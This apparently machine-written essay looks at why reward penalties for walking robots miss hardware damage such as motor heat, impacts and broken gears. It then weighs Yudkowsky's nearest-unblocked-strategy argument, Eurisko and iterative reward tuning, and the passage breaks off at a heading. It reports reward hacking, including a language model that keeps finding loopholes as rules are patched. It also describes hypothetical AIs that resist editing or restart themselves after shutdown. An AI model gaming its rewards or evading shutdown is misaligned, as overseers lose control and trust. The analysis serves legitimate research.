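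A typical reward for a walking robot combines a positive term for following a commanded velocity with several small penalties. The most common penalize joint torque, joint speed, joint acceleration and the change in action from one step to the next. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot* (2026) uses all four and a separate term for torque limits.

Designers often intend these terms to protect the hardware. *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (2024) penalizes torque to save energy and avoid damaging the actuators, and it penalizes joint speed and acceleration to avoid vibration. *Humanoid Parkour Learning* (2024) penalizes torque to protect the motors, and it also penalizes contact forces above a threshold. But each penalty only approximates the load that does the damage, and that load can rise while the penalty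 stays small.

| Load on the hardware | Closest common penalty | How the load can rise anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Motor temperature | Joint torque or power | One motor does most of the work for many minutes |
| Battery current and voltage | Joint power | Several motors draw their peak current at the same moment |
| Gearbox load | Motor torque | A footfall or a kick drives the gears from outside |
| Foot impact | Joint acceleration, action change | The foot follows a smooth path but lands fast |
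| Structural fatigue | Usually none | The robot takes more steps, each within its limits |

*SafeFall* (2025), which trains humanoids to fall with less damage, separates three of these loads: contact force, joint torque and joint reaction force. When a robot stands on a nearly straight leg, for example, the knee needs little torque, but its bearings still carry the robot's weight. The reward also weights contact forces by how fragile the affected part is, with a weight of 1,000 for the most sensitive parts and 1 or 0.5 for the others.

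### Why a motor can overheat within its torque limit

Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *Olaf*, built a walking robot of the animated snowman and modeled the temperature of its neck motors as

$$\dot T = -\alpha\,(T - T_{\text{ambient}}) + \beta\,\tau^2$$

Torque $\tau$ is proportional to current, and the heat in the windings is proportional to the square of the current. Under a steady workload, the motor's temperature settles at $T_{\text{ambient}}$ plus $\beta/\alpha$ times the average of $\tau^2$. A motor that alternates between 0 and 20 newton-metres has the same average torque as one that holds 10, but it produces twice the heat. Both motors can stay well below the torque limit, which applies to the torque at each instant.

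Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, measured motor heating on the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Each hip or thigh motor gives off about 0.49 watts of heat per squared newton-metre of torque, so holding 10 newton-metres without moving produces about 49 watts. A penalty on mechanical power misses this heat because mechanical power is torque times speed, and the speed is zero. The windings' resistance also rises with temperature, so the same torque produces about 24% more heat at 85 °C than at 25 °C.

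Heat also builds up too slowly to appear in training. An extra 10 watts in one motor would eventually raise its temperature by about 20 degrees, but only by about half a degree in the first 20 seconds. Training episodes for walking robots often last about 20 seconds, so even a direct penalty on temperature would barely distinguish a hot gait from a cool one.

Adding up torque over all the joints can also hide the overheating of a single motor. The Go2 shuts down when any one motor reaches about 86 °C. Two motors at 10 newton-metres each have the same sum of squared torques as one motor at 14.1 and one at rest, but the single working motor gives off twice as much heat as either motor in the pair. In 2019, *Thermal Recovery of Multi-Limbed Robots with Electric Actuators* showed that a strategy based on temperature could cool dangerously warm actuators faster than one that only minimized effort.

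### Quadrupeds with and without a heat penalty

Two related studies used the Unitree A1, an older four-legged robot. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) walked it on flat ground. In *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026) walked it over slopes, grass, cobblestones and stairs. Ségas and colleagues tested the Go2 in a large hall and on a factory circuit. All three studies used temperature readings from the robots' own motor sensors.

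| Study and task | Without heat penalty | With heat penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues: A1, 3 kg load, flat ground | Stopped after about 7 minutes | Over 26 minutes, until the battery ran out |
| Wan and colleagues: A1, 3 kg load, 650 m outdoors | Overheated in about 5 minutes, less than halfway | Finished in about 13 minutes |
| Ségas and colleagues: Go2, 5 kg load, flat ground | Shut down after 19 minutes (1.1 km) | 174 minutes (10.0 km), until the battery ran out |
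| Ségas and colleagues: Go2, no load, factory circuit | Shut down after 111 minutes (6.2 km) | 193 minutes (11.2 km), until the battery ran out |

On the A1, the front-left knee motor overheated in both studies. The A1's ordinary reward penalized joint acceleration and changes in action but not torque. The Go2's ordinary reward penalized quantities more closely related to heating, namely joint power and uneven power between joints, but the robot still overheated. The ordinary policy ran in the cooler room in both Go2 comparisons, so room temperature doesn't explain those results.

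Policies that keep the motors cooler make the robot stand taller. The torque at a knee is the force on the foot times the horizontal distance between the knee and the line of that force, so 60 newtons at 10 centimetres requires 6 newton-metres. Straightening the leg enough to halve the distance also halves the torque, which cuts the heat to a quarter. In simulations by Qian and colleagues, the robot pushed on the ground about as hard as before with much less joint torque. On the real Go2, total power fell from 244 to 142 watts. The electronics use about 44 watts even when the robot is resting, so the power used for walking roughly halved.

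When Ségas and colleagues added the heat penalty, however, they also removed the terms for joint power, power distribution and body height. Their simulations include a cleaner comparison, which keeps the ordinary reward and adds the largest penalty on squared torque that training could tolerate. The table gives the temperature at which a thermal model predicts the hottest motor would settle with a 5 kg load in 30 °C air. The model's average error on real runs was below 1 °C.

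| Reward | Hottest motor |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 131 °C |
| Ordinary plus squared torque | 80 °C |
| Heat penalty, weight used on the robot | 72 °C |
| Heat penalty, 1.5 times that weight | 67 °C |

The torque penalty alone produced 51 of the 59 degrees of improvement. Much of the overheating therefore came from giving too little weight to torque, which robot designers already know how to penalize. The remaining 8 degrees still matter, because 80 °C is only 6 degrees below shutdown.

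### Did optimization raise the heat?

These comparisons rule out the simplest explanation, that any gait at this speed and load would overheat the motors, but they don't show that training increased the heat. Unitree's stock controller also overheated a Go2, after about two hours on flat ground with no load. The ordinary learned policy lasted a similar time on the factory circuit, 111 minutes, although the terrain and room temperature were different.

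Qian and colleagues report that on flat ground their cool policy followed commands about as well as the hot one. The ordinary reward therefore barely favored either, which seems enough to explain the hot gait there. The hot gait may earn more reward on stairs, where the heat-penalized Go2 policy had 18–19% more velocity error in simulation, or about 0.02 to 0.03 m/s, so the tracking reward slightly favors the hotter policy. A better test would be to compute the predicted motor temperatures at intervals while the ordinary policy trains and see whether they rise with its reward. The thermal model makes this easy, but none of the three papers reports it.

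The snowman robot's body and task are the more likely cause of its overheating. Müller and colleagues attribute the frequent overheating in early experiments to a heavy head supported by small motors in a slim neck under a costume. The reward function penalizes torque, but it also rewards the policy for matching an animator's head poses, and any controller that held those poses would need about the same torque.

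### What a heat penalty does to the rest of the behavior

When the reward includes a penalty for motor temperature, the exact form of that penalty determines how much margin the robot keeps. Wan and colleagues keep an ordinary walking policy and train a second network to correct it. Their heat penalty is close to zero for cool motors and grows steeply from about 50 °C, with a threshold of 60 °C. In 800-second simulated walks, the hottest motor on most robots peaked just below the threshold. The policy thus used most of the allowed temperature range, as one would expect when low temperatures incur almost no penalty.

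Ségas and colleagues start penalizing at 40 °C, and they penalize the temperature at which the current gait would eventually settle, $T_{ss}$. This depends on torque and joint speed averaged over about a second, so training gets a useful signal almost immediately. The penalty over the 12 motors is

$$\left(\frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{12}\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{T_{ss,i}-40}{80-40}\right)^{20}\right)^{1/20}$$

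The high exponent makes the penalty depend mostly on the hottest motor. The formula gives 1 if all twelve motors are heading for 80 °C, and 0.88 if only one is and the others are heading for 40 °C. A plain average would give 0.08 in the second case.

They also closed two loopholes before training. They rejected a penalty on the variance in temperature between motors, because a policy could reduce it by heating the cool ones. Their thermal model includes cooling from moving air, which depends on how fast the robot walks. They calculated this cooling from the commanded speed instead of the actual speed to prevent reward hacking. Otherwise a policy could presumably have lowered its predicted temperatures by walking faster than the operator asked.

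In simulations by Wan and colleagues, a heat penalty cut overheating from about 70% of trials to under 10% when robots started up a staircase with motors already at 58 °C. But the robot drifted off its path in about 70% of the stair trials. They explain that it changes heading to slow the rise in temperature. When they instead trained a single network with the heat penalty on rough terrain, the robot ended up standing still.

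A cooler gait may also load other parts more. In simulations by Qian and colleagues, the cool policy stepped more often with similar peak forces on the feet, so the feet and gears went through more load cycles per minute. Whether this shortens their life is unknown, because none of these studies measured fatigue.

### Footsteps louder than other controllers make

Unlike the heat studies, the evidence on impacts includes a comparison with other controllers walking at the same speed. In *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot*, Watanabe, Miki and colleagues (2025) studied aibo, Sony's robot dog, whose owners complain about its footsteps. They used a microphone in the robot's head to compare the noise of four controllers. The loudest was a learned policy with an ordinary reward, followed by Sony's two hand-tuned controllers. The quietest was a learned policy with extra penalties on foot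 contact speed, joint acceleration and angular acceleration of the body.

In simulation, those penalties cut the foot's contact speed from 0.417 to 0.123 m/s. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so each kilogram of the moving foot hits the ground with about 91% less energy. The quiet policy could also soften its joints just before landing, which the ordinary policy could not. Without that ability, the penalties still reduced the noise, though by less.

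The loud gait climbed slopes of up to 7 degrees, the steepest of any controller tested, while the quietest policy was the worst climber. But a version trained on higher bumps climbed about as well and was among the quietest, so good climbing didn't require that much noise.

Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QuietWalk*, ran a similar test on the Unitree G1 humanoid at 1.2 m/s. They estimated the vertical force on each foot from the motion of the joints and penalized the sum of the squares:

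$$r_{\text{impact}} = -\alpha\,(f_{\text{left}}^2 + f_{\text{right}}^2)$$

Over a steady gait, the average total force has to equal the robot's weight, so the policy can reduce this penalty only by spreading the force more evenly over time or between the robot's feet. The penalized policy lowered the mean noise from 89.5 to 82.3 dB and the peak from 104.3 to 99.3 dB, averaged over four floor materials with the robot barefoot. The drop in the mean cuts the sound power by about four fifths.

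Hu and colleagues also recorded Unitree's built-in controller. Its mean noise differed from the quiet policy's by 4.2 dB, and they imply that Unitree's controller was quieter. Even if it was louder by that amount, it was still 3 dB quieter than the ordinary learned policy. As far as noise indicates force, on both robots a policy optimized without an impact penalty hit the floor harder than an existing controller did at the same speed.

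Noise is an imperfect measure of damage, and neither study tracked wear. The force estimates on the G1 are also available only every 20 milliseconds, so they may miss the sharpest part of an impact.

Penalizing one load sometimes reduces another. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) constrained the energy a humanoid used for walking and found that the robot also took lighter steps and shook its body less. Designers can't count on this, since Watanabe and colleagues point to earlier energy-efficient gaits that were no quieter.

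### Broken gears and a power limit

The clearest report of broken parts comes from robot soccer. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues trained policies for miniature humanoids in simulation and ran them on real robots. Energetic gaits and kicks broke gears in the knees. After the researchers added a penalty for torque peaks above 5 newton-metres, the gears rarely broke. The paper doesn't give the number of breakages before or after the change.

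The final policy walked at 0.57 m/s, nearly three times as fast as the scripted controller's 0.20 m/s, so protecting the knees did not prevent faster walking. But there is no scripted gait at 0.57 m/s to compare it with. Any gait that fast might have strained this cheap robot's knees, and kicking a ball hard certainly loads them.

In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot to run at 5.2 m/s, more than three times the top speed of its default controller. They penalized joint torque, speed and acceleration, changes in action, and the speed at which the feet hit the ground, but did not model the limits on power distribution in simulation. On the real robot, the knee motors struggled to produce enough torque to swing the legs forward, and the legs moved more slowly than in simulation.

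Miller and colleagues don't report any damage from this. The policy's actions required power that the simulator wrongly supplied, and a torque penalty would not have corrected that modeling error. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026) identifies a related error in the usual linear motor model, which ignores part of the voltage that the motor uses up at high speed. The model therefore overestimates the available torque when a running robot needs it most.

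### Contact force in manipulation

For robot arms, the load that designers most often need to add is contact force. *FORGE* (2024) trains assembly policies with a penalty that starts at a chosen force $F_{th}$:

$$-\beta\,\max(0,\ \lVert F\rVert - F_{th})$$

Excess force can damage parts or make them slip. Force up to the threshold $F_{th}$ carries no penalty, so the threshold has to include any safety margin. *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) uses a similar penalty.

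Policies respond to a force limit if they receive it as an input. In *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026), a policy that received its force limit changed how hard it tried to advance as the limit changed, which also changed how much of the permitted force it used. A version without that input could still complete the task, but it didn't adjust enough to meet the tightest limit.

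A torque penalty is a poor substitute for an enforced limit. *MoDem-V2* (2023) varied the penalty's weight over three orders of magnitude in simulated manipulation tasks and found about as many safety violations as without the penalty. The penalty could reduce torque later in training, but it didn't prevent a large spike when the robot first began learning from its own actions. *SHaRe-RL* (2025), which trains a real arm to assemble industrial connectors, therefore enforces a force limit beneath the policy. The limit is high while the arm moves freely and drops when the arm touches something.

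Measuring excess force also requires choosing a limit. *ReForce* (2026) used repeated trials to set limits for a robot hand, at 1 newton for gripping a paper cup and 3 newtons for using tongs. It chose these levels because they avoided visible deformation or unsafe contact, so hidden damage would not be counted.

### A thin published record

The endurance results on real quadrupeds are large but seem to come from a single run per policy in each setting. Qian and colleagues could not start their outdoor runs at the same motor temperature. The most careful comparisons used several training seeds but were done in simulation.

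Papers mention many hardware problems only in passing. Ségas and colleagues collected a few examples from other groups. One team slowed its robot down in summer to protect the front-leg motors, and another found heat concentrating in the hips of a robot with wheeled legs. The broken knees in robot soccer and the snowman robot's hot neck are also mentioned only briefly, in papers about other achievements.

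We can't estimate how often learned policies overload their hardware from the published cases, because researchers mostly describe a failure when they have a remedy to present, and those whose motors stayed cool have little reason to say so. Ségas and colleagues have at least released 48 hours of temperature, torque and power recordings from two Go2 robots, so others can check the heating results. Comparable data on gear wear or cracked frames would take far longer to collect and would probably require running some robots until they broke.

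## The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument

When a robot overheats its motors or stamps on the floor, its designers usually add a penalty for whatever went wrong. AI alignment researchers have long argued that such additions often fail, because the optimizer moves to a similar behavior that the new penalty doesn't cover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's first researchers, set out the argument in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. (Arbital was a wiki with many articles on AI alignment.)

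His example is an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. When its programmers make it more capable, it can consider more plans, and it starts planning to give people heroin. They subtract 100 points for that, and after its next improvement it plans to give people cocaine. They penalize every prohibited drug, and it considers inventing a new drug. Broader penalties lead it to plan a separate machine that administers heroin, then to pay humans to do it, then to advertise heroin to the public. One more penalty seems to work, and the AI goes back to helping with the garbage. By the time it discovers how to make brains produce extreme levels of their own opiates, it is capable enough to stop the programmers from editing it.

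In symbols, the programmers replace the objective $U_i$ with

$$U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i$$

where $P_i$ is negative for the behavior they want to exclude and zero for everything else. Outside the penalized region, the new objective ranks every option exactly as the old one did. When new options become available, the best of them may therefore closely resemble the one the programmers just excluded.

This happens because penalizing the highest-ranked option leaves the next-highest one at the top. The AI doesn't need any special attachment to drugs. In an early draft of the article, preserved in its revision history on LessWrong, Yudkowsky stresses that the AI "is not secretly an evil genie".

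### Four premises and a cup

Yudkowsky lists three preconditions, which are easier to test as four premises:

1. The objective ranks a bad option highest.
2. The added penalty covers only part of what is wrong with that option.
3. A close variant outside the penalty scores almost as well.
4. The optimizer can find that variant.

If all four conditions hold, the optimizer moves to the variant. Suppose a robot arm carries a block to a bin, a cup stands in the way, and faster deliveries earn more reward.

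| Way across the table | Reward | Does the cup move? |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper pushes the cup aside | 10 | yes |
| Forearm pushes the cup aside | 9.5 | yes |
| Carried block pushes the cup aside | 9 | yes |
| Arm goes around the cup | 7 | no |

With no penalty, the best policy pushes the cup with the gripper. If the designers subtract 5 points for contact between gripper and cup, the best policy uses the forearm. If they penalize the forearm too, it uses the block. Raising the gripper penalty from 5 to 5,000 makes no difference, because the forearm is already the better choice at any penalty above 0.5.

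The argument applies only if the reward favors pushing the cup. The arm might instead hit the cup because its camera places the cup 5 cm too far to the left. If the designers then penalize gripper contact, the forearm could hit the cup for the same reason, even though neither collision earns any reward. Yudkowsky mentions a similar case, an imaginary early chess program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid that move, it might throw the queen onto the left edge. A run of similar failures can therefore come from a persistent error in the model or the search.

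The most direct remedy is to penalize the outcome. If the designers subtract more than 3 points whenever the cup moves, whatever moved it, the best policy is to go around the cup. A penalty of 2 would be too small, since pushing the cup with the gripper would still earn 8 points, against 7 for going around. The designers also have to measure the right outcome. If the cup is full and they track only its position, the arm can jolt the table and spill the coffee without a penalty. They could also leave the reward unchanged and put a fixed rail around the cup. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes between revising what an agent is rewarded for and changing an environment that allows too much, although it notes that the two overlap.

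Sometimes the close variants earn little reward. If lifting the gripper clear of the cup took so long that the forearm route earned only 6 points, and the block route earned no more, a penalty on the gripper alone would make the arm go around the cup. "Nearest" is slightly misleading because the optimizer moves to the best remaining option, which is near the old one only if similar behaviors earn similar rewards.

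The table also makes the problem look smaller than it usually is, because three penalties cover every way of pushing the cup. Yudkowsky contrasts tic-tac-toe, where a designer can check every square, with rich domains, where nobody can be sure of having listed every relevant nearby strategy. A real arm might also move the cup by dragging the tray it sits on or pushing a box into it.

Finally, the search may be too weak to find the forearm route. If random exploration produces that route once in a million runs, an arm that trains for 100,000 runs has less than a 10% chance of trying it. Small training steps may also fail to reach it if the gripper and forearm both touch the cup in the motions between the two routes, which incurs the penalty. This protection may disappear with a larger network or a longer training run. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine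 Intelligence Research Institute, finds that more capable models exploit their rewards in more sophisticated ways.

### Does the sequence end?

The most direct experiment on repeated patching uses language models. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to earn high scores in simulated rule systems, many based on real regulations whose loopholes regulators later closed. After each round of training, they turned every successful exploit into a written patch and added it to the model's instructions. A strategy that violated a patch earned nothing.

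Five of these environments continued for 100 rounds, and new loopholes kept accumulating throughout. Many patches targeted the wording of an exploit and left its mechanism intact. In the drug patent and credit card environments, the model adapted its strategies to the wording of the patches and kept the underlying exploit. However, the best scores mostly came early, and many later strategies scored poorly. The patches seem to have made the exploits less valuable without stopping new ones from appearing.

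Larger penalties had little effect, as with the gripper. When Liu, Mou and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the historical ones. Weakening the search helped somewhat. Making the model's outputs less random had the largest effect of any training change they tried, cutting the share of known loopholes it found from 70% to 57% in three environments.

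*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) treats this pattern as structural, with each fix tending to bring new gaming along dimensions nobody was monitoring. But *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) provides a counterexample. Its tool searches for ways to cheat on benchmarks for AI agents, patches them and searches again. On four of the better-designed benchmarks, the rate of successful cheating fell in each of three rounds, and two ended up fully patched. The most resistant benchmarks isolated the agent well and scored its work by fixed rules, which presumably left fewer neighboring exploits. A stronger search might still find exploits that this tool missed.

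### Full budgets and extreme optima

A policy can reach the limit a constraint sets even when the constraint has no loophole. If the designers count every movement of the cup and allow it on at most 10% of runs, the best policy pushes the cup on exactly 10%, and lowering the limit protects the cup. If they count only contact with the gripper, the robot still pushes the cup with its forearm on every run, even when the limit is zero. Tighter limits on the painted circle similarly led to more broken vases.

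Edge instantiation is a separate claim by Yudkowsky that an objective's maximum tends to fall at an extreme that people would find bizarre. His example in *Edge instantiation*, last edited in 2016, is an AI that has to produce as many smiles as possible and fills the universe with microscopic smiley faces, because smaller faces leave room for more of them. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with observing that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values.

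This can happen without an earlier patch. A large enough penalty for moving the cup makes the arm go around it, but if the reward depends on speed and not on clearance, the fastest route may pass a millimetre from the cup.

The two problems can occur together. In another example from Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, an AI told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop. Its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds other machines to do the flooding. The article adds that even if the objective gives full marks for four buckets and nothing for more, the AI may still build extra machines, because they raise the probability of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99%.

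However, optima aren't always extreme. In a blog post about a rule of thumb from spacecraft design, Cook points out that a linear objective with linear constraints has its optimum at a corner, but that in practice the best design is often somewhere in the middle. If the arm's reward rises in proportion to speed and its penalty for motor effort rises with the square of speed, the best speed is intermediate.

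### What "patch-resistant" means

Yudkowsky calls the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem patch-resistant. Arbital's *Patch resistance* defines a problem as patch-resistant if most simple fixes would just make it reappear somewhere else. Such a problem may still be solvable. According to the revision history on LessWrong, the label is relative to the current state of the art. Someone who believes that an AI whose goals covered everything people value would avoid most of the problem could still call it patch-resistant, because nobody yet knows how to build such an AI.

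The article gives two main causes. One is that some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal. If programmers penalize an AI for deleting its shutdown function, it may write another function that restarts it after shutdown. If they penalize that too, it may build a separate system to pursue its goals while it is off. The other cause is that what people want is too complicated for a simple rule to capture, so correcting one part of the rule leaves the rest as wrong as before.

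The shutdown example applies only to highly capable systems, since it requires an AI that can plan around its programmers and rewrite its own code, and an arm that learned to move blocks cannot do either. The end of the heroin story also requires an AI that can resist editing, and the whole story depends on repeated gains in capability that open up new options. Yudkowsky says edge instantiation is much less severe for less advanced systems.

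Yudkowsky's preconditions for the basic mechanism cover any search that, when one option is blocked, may find a similar one that meets the same criterion. Reinforcement learning is such a search, even if the finished policy does no planning. Yudkowsky also gives the example of people who respond to a new law by doing whatever barely complies with its wording. The complexity of human wants matters for robots too, but less so when the designers mainly want a few objects to stay where they are.

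In the comments on Arbital, a reader named Paul agreed with most of the argument but doubted that anyone would build a system that maximizes something subject to ad hoc penalties, because the approach looks "totally doomed". Yudkowsky suggested that they might really disagree about whether advanced AI will maximize anything across a rich set of options. Robot designers add ad hoc penalties to their rewards, and many of the resulting robots walk well, so the approach can evidently work for a limited machine with a narrow task.

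### Learning the rule behind the patches

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a solution in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. In his example, a hurried cleaning robot breaks a white vase. Its designers add a patch that forbids breaking white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and after the next patch, a red one. Armstrong suggested that the robot should treat the patches as examples and infer a general rule against breaking vases. He hoped the method might extend much further, so that an AI might infer from rules against vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying drunk people that it shouldn't imprison small children. He left open whether enough examples would make this work, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate people instead.

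Yudkowsky's article already contains an objection to relying on examples labeled by people. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated shape. "Bad ways of making people happy" also sounds like one category and may be far more intricate. He therefore expects that the labeled examples would leave some dimensions uncovered, and that the problem would return when the AI gained new options.

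One commenter on Armstrong's post was more hopeful because neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colors. Another replied that this helps only when the simpler rule is the right one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards may be that they come from the button, in which case the AI would learn to get the button pressed.

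Penalties for pushing the cup with the gripper, forearm and block fit the rule "don't move the cup". They fit equally well with "don't touch the cup with the arm or anything it holds", which would allow the arm to move the cup by dragging its tray. An acceptable example in which the gripper brushes the cup without moving it would rule out the second rule, so a well-chosen example can be more useful than several additional patches.

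Another commenter found the vase patches unrealistic, because a child whose grandfather scolds him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break blue ones. Armstrong later wrote in the comments that he no longer really agreed with the post, but he didn't explain why there. The loophole experiment doesn't settle the question either. The language model received every patch in its instructions, but training rewarded it for high scores within the literal rules, so it had no incentive to infer their purpose.

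### Eurisko's two tournaments

A commenter on Armstrong's post offered Eurisko as a real AI that found nearby unblocked strategies several times. Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program, designed fleets for a tournament of the science-fiction wargame Traveller. Players had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on ships, under some 200 pages of rules. Eurisko won in 1981, and won again in 1982 after the organizers changed the rules.

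Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, confirms the main details. One of Eurisko's rules of thumb was to see what happens when one thing fills two roles. The game required each fleet to hold back some of its tonnage as fuel tenders, and this rule of thumb led Eurisko to use warships as tenders. When front-line ships suffered damage, they traded places with the fresh warships behind them. The organizers made trading places slower for 1982. Lenat writes that the changes created more loopholes than they removed. In one new loophole, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

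That is fairly close to the old trick, since both get damaged ships out of the way. But it was one of the loopholes the new rules created, whereas in Yudkowsky's argument the patch merely fails to cover a variant. The fleets as a whole differed much more. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* that most of the 1981 ships were slow and heavily armored, while most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armor. Eurisko kept its general design rules and used them to find a different part of the rulebook to exploit.

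Eurisko's rule that the best choice was almost always nearly extreme, but not quite, also bears on edge instantiation. Its 1981 fleet had 96 of the permitted 100 ships. Eurisko also exploited a game rule under which a hit cut a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten. It designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and the ship fought on as before.

Lenat reviewed Eurisko's results about every 12 hours of machine time, discarded rules he considered bad, and credited himself with about 60% of the 1981 win. Human players looked for loopholes too. In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft of rule changes for 1982, Housman (1982) complains that many players were using robot pilots to get around a limit on pilots, and suggests making the ban on robots more specific. He also proposes ending mid-battle repairs and giving every shot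 at a fighter some chance of hitting, which would have weakened the tiny, unhittable ship in Eurisko's first fleet.

The commenter's "several times" is somewhat exaggerated. The organizers closed several loopholes between the two tournaments, but Eurisko competed only once under revised rules. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the organizers announced the final 1982 rules only about a week beforehand. After Eurisko won anyway, they told Lenat they would stop holding the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, and he did not enter.

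## Adding penalties one by one in robot reward design

Yudkowsky's imaginary programmers add one penalty at a time, and people who train real robots do much the same. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of methods that automate this work, describes the usual loop, in which researchers propose a reward, train a policy, look at its behavior, revise the reward and train again. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh et al., 2023) reports that this process often takes several months for legged robots. If the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument applies to ordinary robots, penalizing a bad behavior during those months should sometimes have led to a close variant of it.

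### Twelve terms for a walking humanoid

*RuN* (2025), which trains walking policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid, includes a typical table of reward terms. Its twelve rows cover everything meant to keep the robot's movement orderly. The table gives formulas and weights but no reasons, so the reasons in the last column below come from papers that use similar terms. The reasons for falls, tilting and joint limits come from *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026). Those for foot force and joint acceleration come from *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024), which trained a four-legged robot called Solo-12. The rest come from Kim and colleagues.

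| Term in *RuN* | Weight | Reason for a similar term elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Staying up (bonus) | 1.0 | – |
| Ending the run early | −200 | discourage falls |
| Tilted body | −2.0 | keep the robot upright |
| Rolling and pitching speed | −0.05 | avoid noisy body motion |
| Energy | −0.00001 | – |
| Change in action | −0.04 | prevent motor vibration |
| Change in the change in action | −0.06 | prevent motor vibration |
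| Joint acceleration | −0.00000005 | smooth motion that transfers to hardware |
| Joint past its limit | −2.0 | avoid unsafe joint positions |
| Joint far from its default angle | −0.2 | keep a normal posture |
| Sliding feet | −1.0 | prevent slipping |
| Foot force above a threshold | −0.003 | avoid hitting the ground too hard |

The weights don't show which terms matter most, because the quantities have different units. Squared joint accelerations are very large numbers, so even a tiny weight can have an effect.

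A stated reason for a penalty also doesn't establish that the engineers saw the fault in their own robot. They may have added a term to "prevent slipping" after watching their robot slip, or they may have copied it from an earlier paper. Only a few papers describe the fault itself. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) penalizes both feet leaving the ground together because its humanoid hopped when told to walk backward, though not when walking forward or sideways.

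Some reward terms are meant to counteract others. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes tilted feet because a robot that is slightly off balance may otherwise stay that way to avoid the penalty for moving. The paper presents this as an intuition, so it may not describe an observed failure.

### A sequence recorded round by round

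Kim and colleagues publish an unusual log of every round of tuning in a small simulated example. The robot had to move forward at more than 1 m/s with little torque. When the reward covered only speed and torque, the robot's body hit the ground, its feet slid and it didn't trot. Kim and colleagues fixed these faults once with penalties and once with constraints.

| Round | Change | Speed reward | Body contact | Sliding (m/s) | Gait error |
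|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Penalties 1 | body contact, weight 1 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| 2 | raise to 100 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 2.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | raise to 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| 4 | sliding, weight 1 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| 5 | raise to 100 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 6 | raise to 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 7 | lower to 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
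| 8 | gait, weight 100 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 9 | raise to 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Constraints 1 | limit body contact | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.44 | 0.51 |
| 2 | limit sliding to 0.1 m/s | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 3 | limit gait error | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Three of the nine rounds with penalties add a term, and the other six change a weight. Constraints needed the same three additions but no retuning, because a limit of 0.1 m/s means the same thing whatever else is in the reward. The exact reduction, here from nine rounds to three, depends on the weights Kim and colleagues chose to try, in an example they built to show the advantage of constraints.

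The log offers little evidence that fixes produce workarounds. All three faults were present in the first policy, and the engineers dealt with them one at a time. The one possible exception is in round 2, when sliding speed more than doubled as body contact was suppressed. The increase could be a side effect of the fix, but it mostly disappeared in round 3, when body contact reached zero. The way speed was measured may also explain part of the increase. In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues average the speed over every point touching the ground. If they did so here, removing slow-moving body contacts would raise the average even if the feet slid no faster.

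### The flipped brick

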